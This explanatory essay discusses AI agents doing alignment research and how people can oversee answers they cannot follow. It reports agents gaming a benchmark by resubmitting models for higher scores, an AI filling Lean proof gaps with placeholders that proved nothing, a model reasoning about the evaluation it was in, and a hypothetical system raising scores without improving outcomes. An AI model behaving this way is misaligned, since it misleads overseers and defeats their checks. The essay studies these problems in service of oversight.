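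The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all the audits in which another AI model invented situations to provoke the bad behaviour. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 20%. The conditions favoured the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

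Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general ability. But their tests were so small that a drop of about 11 points could pass, and the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases. They say the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

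The paper version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a more modest title. "Well-characterized" is an important limit, because the agents have no score to improve if a kind of misbehaviour is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also leave out harder problems, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

### Safety questions without a score

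The most important safety question may be whether the next system is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute call judgements like this hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because they have no clear standard of success and people tend to get them wrong in systematic ways. Researchers can't give a dangerous system the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it does. They have to test something else, such as honesty in a simulation, and then judge how well the result predicts what the system would do in the real case.

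Reviewers also have to combine the results of separate studies. Suppose ten studies each support the conclusion that a system is safe, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is false only if all ten are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that the conclusion is false is 1 in 10 billion. But if all ten would be wrong if a shared assumption were false, and that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Ten studies by copies of the same model probably share several such assumptions, and a reviewer could approve each study without noticing them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, current versions of debate don't solve this because they don't track how errors in different parts of an argument are connected.

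Human research has the same faults, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to find in research by AI. Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that people overlook, and some of the arguments may use concepts that people lack. Physicists believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory made them give it up. With a dangerous AI system, people might discover the mistake only when it causes a disaster. This argument is about what could go wrong, not how often it does, but a high score on ten benchmarks doesn't refute it.

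### The right to decide

If an AI system usually makes good decisions for reasons nobody can follow, people might still ask what gives it the right to decide. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume that rulers and the people they govern have roughly similar minds. He examines a hypothetical superintelligent system that has limited authority over one area of policy and at least tries to do its job.

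Rost first considers central banks, whose reasoning most citizens can't follow either. A bank may explain itself poorly, but its governors must still answer questions from legislators, who have economists to advise them and can see whether prices are stable. Politicians can also appoint new governors. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work.

With a superintelligent system, Rost argues, the checks fail together:

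- *Legitimacy*, on one influential view, requires reasons that citizens could accept. They can't judge whether to accept reasons they can't follow.
- *Accountability* requires someone to assess the system's explanations and performance.
- *Non-domination* means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in people's lives, even if they never use it. To control the system, people must be able to tell when to challenge a decision.

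All three depend on overseers who can evaluate the system independently. Winter (2026) likewise argues in *Suspicious Minds*, published in Lawfare, that AI systems people can't monitor undermine accountability.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of the first. An American court allowed judges to use it though its maker kept the method secret. The method was simple, so people could have followed it if the maker had disclosed it. Rost thinks people normally couldn't follow a superintelligent system's reasoning even if it were disclosed, because the system's advantage would come from thinking in ways they can't.

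People may be able to check an answer even if finding it took methods beyond human ability. For example, they can inspect a girder for rust or multiply the proposed factors of a large number. Rost's argument therefore goes too far as a general claim, but it is stronger for decisions such as how to divide a country's water between farms and cities, which no single fact could settle.

Rost concedes that good outcomes might still justify relying on such a system. He calls this the strongest case for government by AI and says people shouldn't dismiss it. On this view, citizens needn't understand an authority's reasons if following it helps them do what they already have reason to do. But they still need to know whether the outcomes are good, and a system that understood their measures better than they did could raise its scores on them without improving anything else. Rost suggests limiting its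 authority to areas where people can judge the outcomes for themselves. One could object that he built the conclusion into the theory by starting from democratic principles. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a fair answer, though it won't persuade someone who cares only about outcomes.

### Keeping people who can understand

If oversight depends on people who can evaluate answers, someone has to train them. Park (2026) argues in *Automation Without Understanding* that the United States is cutting back its training of mathematicians just as AI systems begin to do mathematics. An automated water plant keeps engineers who understand water chemistry because it will eventually fail in a way its designers didn't expect. Courts would keep human judges even if machines wrote flawless opinions, because no institution can take responsibility for a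 verdict that nobody understands.

Park's best example is a small neural network that had learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. Its method was based on rotations around a circle, which the researchers could work out only because they already knew the mathematics. Machine checking also needs experts. For example, when one team used an AI system to translate a new result into Lean, the system filled the gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing.

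Park wants AI systems to put the claims behind important decisions into a form that a machine can check. He accepts that a valid proof may still start from false premises or answer a badly specified question. His essay is a plea for funding, and it doesn't show that mathematicians would be the best overseers of, say, medical advice. But he is right that experts need to be trained before a system fails, because training them takes years.

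### Experts and instruments people already trust

One objection is that people have always relied on things they don't understand. Few airline passengers could explain how an aircraft stays up, and some things have been widely used before anyone could explain how they worked. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover its main mechanism until 1971. Doctors were right to prescribe it in the meantime, so a lack of understanding isn't a good enough reason to reject an answer.

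It was reasonable to use aspirin because people could see whether it worked. They gave it to many patients with similar complaints, and a headache that didn't go away was easy to notice. Similarly, a nurse who doesn't know how a thermometer works can put it in melting ice and see whether it shows 0 °C. An AI system that gives thousands of similar answers with visible results can earn trust in the same way.

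Other uses of AI lack these advantages. A superintelligent system's advice may concern a one-off decision, such as whether to try a new way to control an epidemic, so there is no record of similar cases. An AI system, unlike a thermometer, can also recognise that it is being tested, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation it was in. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another who trained elsewhere, but a second copy of the same model will often make the same mistake. Most human experts also have colleagues who understand the subject and can take away their licence. People are therefore right to rely on some answers they don't understand, but the comparison supports this only where they have independent ways to find mistakes.

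### When to act, ask for less or wait

Someone who has an answer she can't follow can decide what to do in five steps:

1. **Compare the question she checked with the decision she has to make.** A proof that a girder can hold a bus doesn't show that the bridge is safe.
2. **Work out the worst plausible result of acting on a wrong answer, and whether anyone could undo it.** She should do the same for waiting, which can also cause harm that nobody can undo.
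3. **Grade the check by how likely it was to fail if the answer was wrong.** A strong check would almost certainly have failed and doesn't rely on the system's honesty, like a Lean proof whose statement experts have confirmed. A good record on similar questions is a partial check. A persuasive explanation is weak, and so is agreement between copies of one model.
4. **Choose an action from the table below.**
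5. **Before acting, decide what observation would show that the answer was wrong, and who will stop if it appears.**

| | Strong check | Partial check | Weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Act | Act and watch the result | Try it on a small scale |
| High stakes, can be undone | Act, with someone ready to reverse it | Run a trial, or ask for a weaker answer that people can follow | Ask for a weaker answer |
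| High stakes, cannot be undone | Act once others have repeated the check | Ask for a weaker answer, and wait if there is none | Wait |

A weaker answer offers less but is easier to follow. It might be a simpler plan, a claim that covers fewer cases, or an answer from a less capable model. According to the business site Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power.

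If she can put rough numbers on the outcomes, she can compare the options directly. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *G* the gain if it is and *L* the loss if it isn't. The expected value of acting is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose a system recommends a new mix of chemicals for a town's water, and the engineers can't explain why it should work. If the system is right, the mix will save £5 million. If it is wrong, the water will corrode the pipes and cause £300 million of damage. Laboratory tests suggest a 2% chance that it is wrong, so the expected value of using the mix is 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 300, a loss of £1.1 million. A simpler mix that the engineers do understand would save only £2 million, but with a 0.1% chance of the same damage, its expected value is a gain of about £1.7 million.

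The town could also wait while the engineers test the first mix on an isolated stretch of pipe, which would cost £300,000. If a good result lowered the chance of an error to 0.5%, the first mix would be worth about £3.2 million after paying for the trial. So the town's best choice is to use the simpler mix for now and run the trial. The trial would give the engineers a stronger check on the first mix, though they still wouldn't understand it.

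These calculations are only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. If that estimate comes mainly from the system itself, the town should treat the check as weak, whatever the formula gives. Waiting isn't always the cautious choice. In a fast-spreading epidemic, doctors might offer an unexplained treatment to a few volunteers who would probably die without it, while continuing the usual care for everyone else.

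A company deciding whether to let an AI system run its safety research faces high stakes and may be unable to undo a mistake. It can check the system's work only partially at most, because the benchmarks cover only failures that people already know about. According to the table, it should give the system the parts of the work that people can score, use a model whose reasoning they can follow for the rest, and postpone anything that neither approach can handle. This is slower and more expensive than handing everything over, and a competitor may not take the same precautions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, made a similar point to OpenAI about readable reasoning. Fortune reported that he urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard, because even if OpenAI went no further, "others might".
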